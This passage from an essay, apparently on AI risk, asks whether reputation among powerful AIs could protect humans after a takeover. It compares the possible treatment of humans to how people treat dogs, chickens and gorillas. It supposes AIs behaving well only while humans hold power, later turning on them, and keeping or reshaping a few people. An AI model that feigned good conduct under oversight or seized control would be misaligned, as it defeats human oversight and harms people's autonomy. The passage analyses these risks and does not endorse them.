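An AI's good behaviour while humans still have power over it would be poor evidence of how it would behave later, because it would have an obvious selfish reason to behave well. Similarly, a lodger who is polite to a landlady who can evict him may be kind, or may just want to keep his room. Other AIs would know that the good behaviour could have been selfish, so they might not be very surprised, or lose trust in the AI, if it later turned on humans.

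Expectations formed during this period could outlast it. In the earlier example, the same AIs might refrain from a harm worth 30 or commit it freely, depending on how many objected at the outset. If laws, contracts and trading habits had made respect for human property routine while humans were strong, each AI might later expect the others to object to a breach, and so hold back. This is a hope about norms, and it works only for harms of moderate value, because few AIs would support a norm that meant each of them giving up 200.

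Carlsmith's example of decency attracting partners is that many European scientists, including Germans, ended up working on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and not for the Nazis. Germany did lose extremely valuable cooperation by persecuting a weaker group. But many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, so they were fleeing for their own safety, not just observing how Germany treated others. They also had somewhere better to go, which an objector would not have if every powerful AI treated humans badly.

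### What success would look like

If reputation protected humans under AI as well as it protects animals under humans, some people would probably be treated very well. Americans keep about 90 million dogs, and many owners would spend thousands of dollars to save one. They also slaughter more than 100 times as many chickens every year. Dogs fare better because people like them, live with them and don't much want to eat them. Intelligence has little to do with it, since pigs seem to be at least as clever as dogs.

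Humans might be lucky enough to be treated the way people treat dogs. AIs are trained on human conversation and might find people interesting or endearing, but they might not feel this way about all eight billion. Keeping a few million might satisfy any fondness they had, and other AIs that felt the same might see nothing wrong with that.

Even cherished dogs have little say in their own lives. Owners decide where they live, whether they breed and, in most places, when they die. Breeders have also changed dogs to suit human tastes. Many French bulldogs, one of America's most popular breeds, struggle to breathe because their faces are so flat. People rarely lose friends for owning one, but a man would lose friends for kicking his bulldog, even though the kick might cause it less suffering than a lifetime of struggling to breathe.

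This resembles the future Soares feared, in which AIs keep humans but alter them. Milburn explains why Nozick would have objected even if the humans were comfortable. On Nozick's account, a meaningful life requires a person to connect freely with things of value beyond himself. The lives of people kept unconscious in vats might be valuable without being meaningful. A pampered human whose AI made every important decision would be better off than the people in vats, but would still be missing a lot.

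So it would not be enough for AIs to penalize each other for cruelty. For humans to keep anything like their present lives, AIs would also have to think worse of each other for profitable and painless harms, such as taking people's homes, managing their reproduction or quietly removing their right to refuse. People seldom penalize each other for doing these things to animals.

Russell's gorillas show what limited success might look like. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000 now. Governments guard them in parks, partly because foreigners admire them, and visitors to Rwanda pay $1,500 each for an hour with a group. Harming a gorilla would ruin a person's reputation in much of the world. But the gorillas live in two small patches of forest surrounded by farms, and nobody is proposing to return the rest of the land they have lost.
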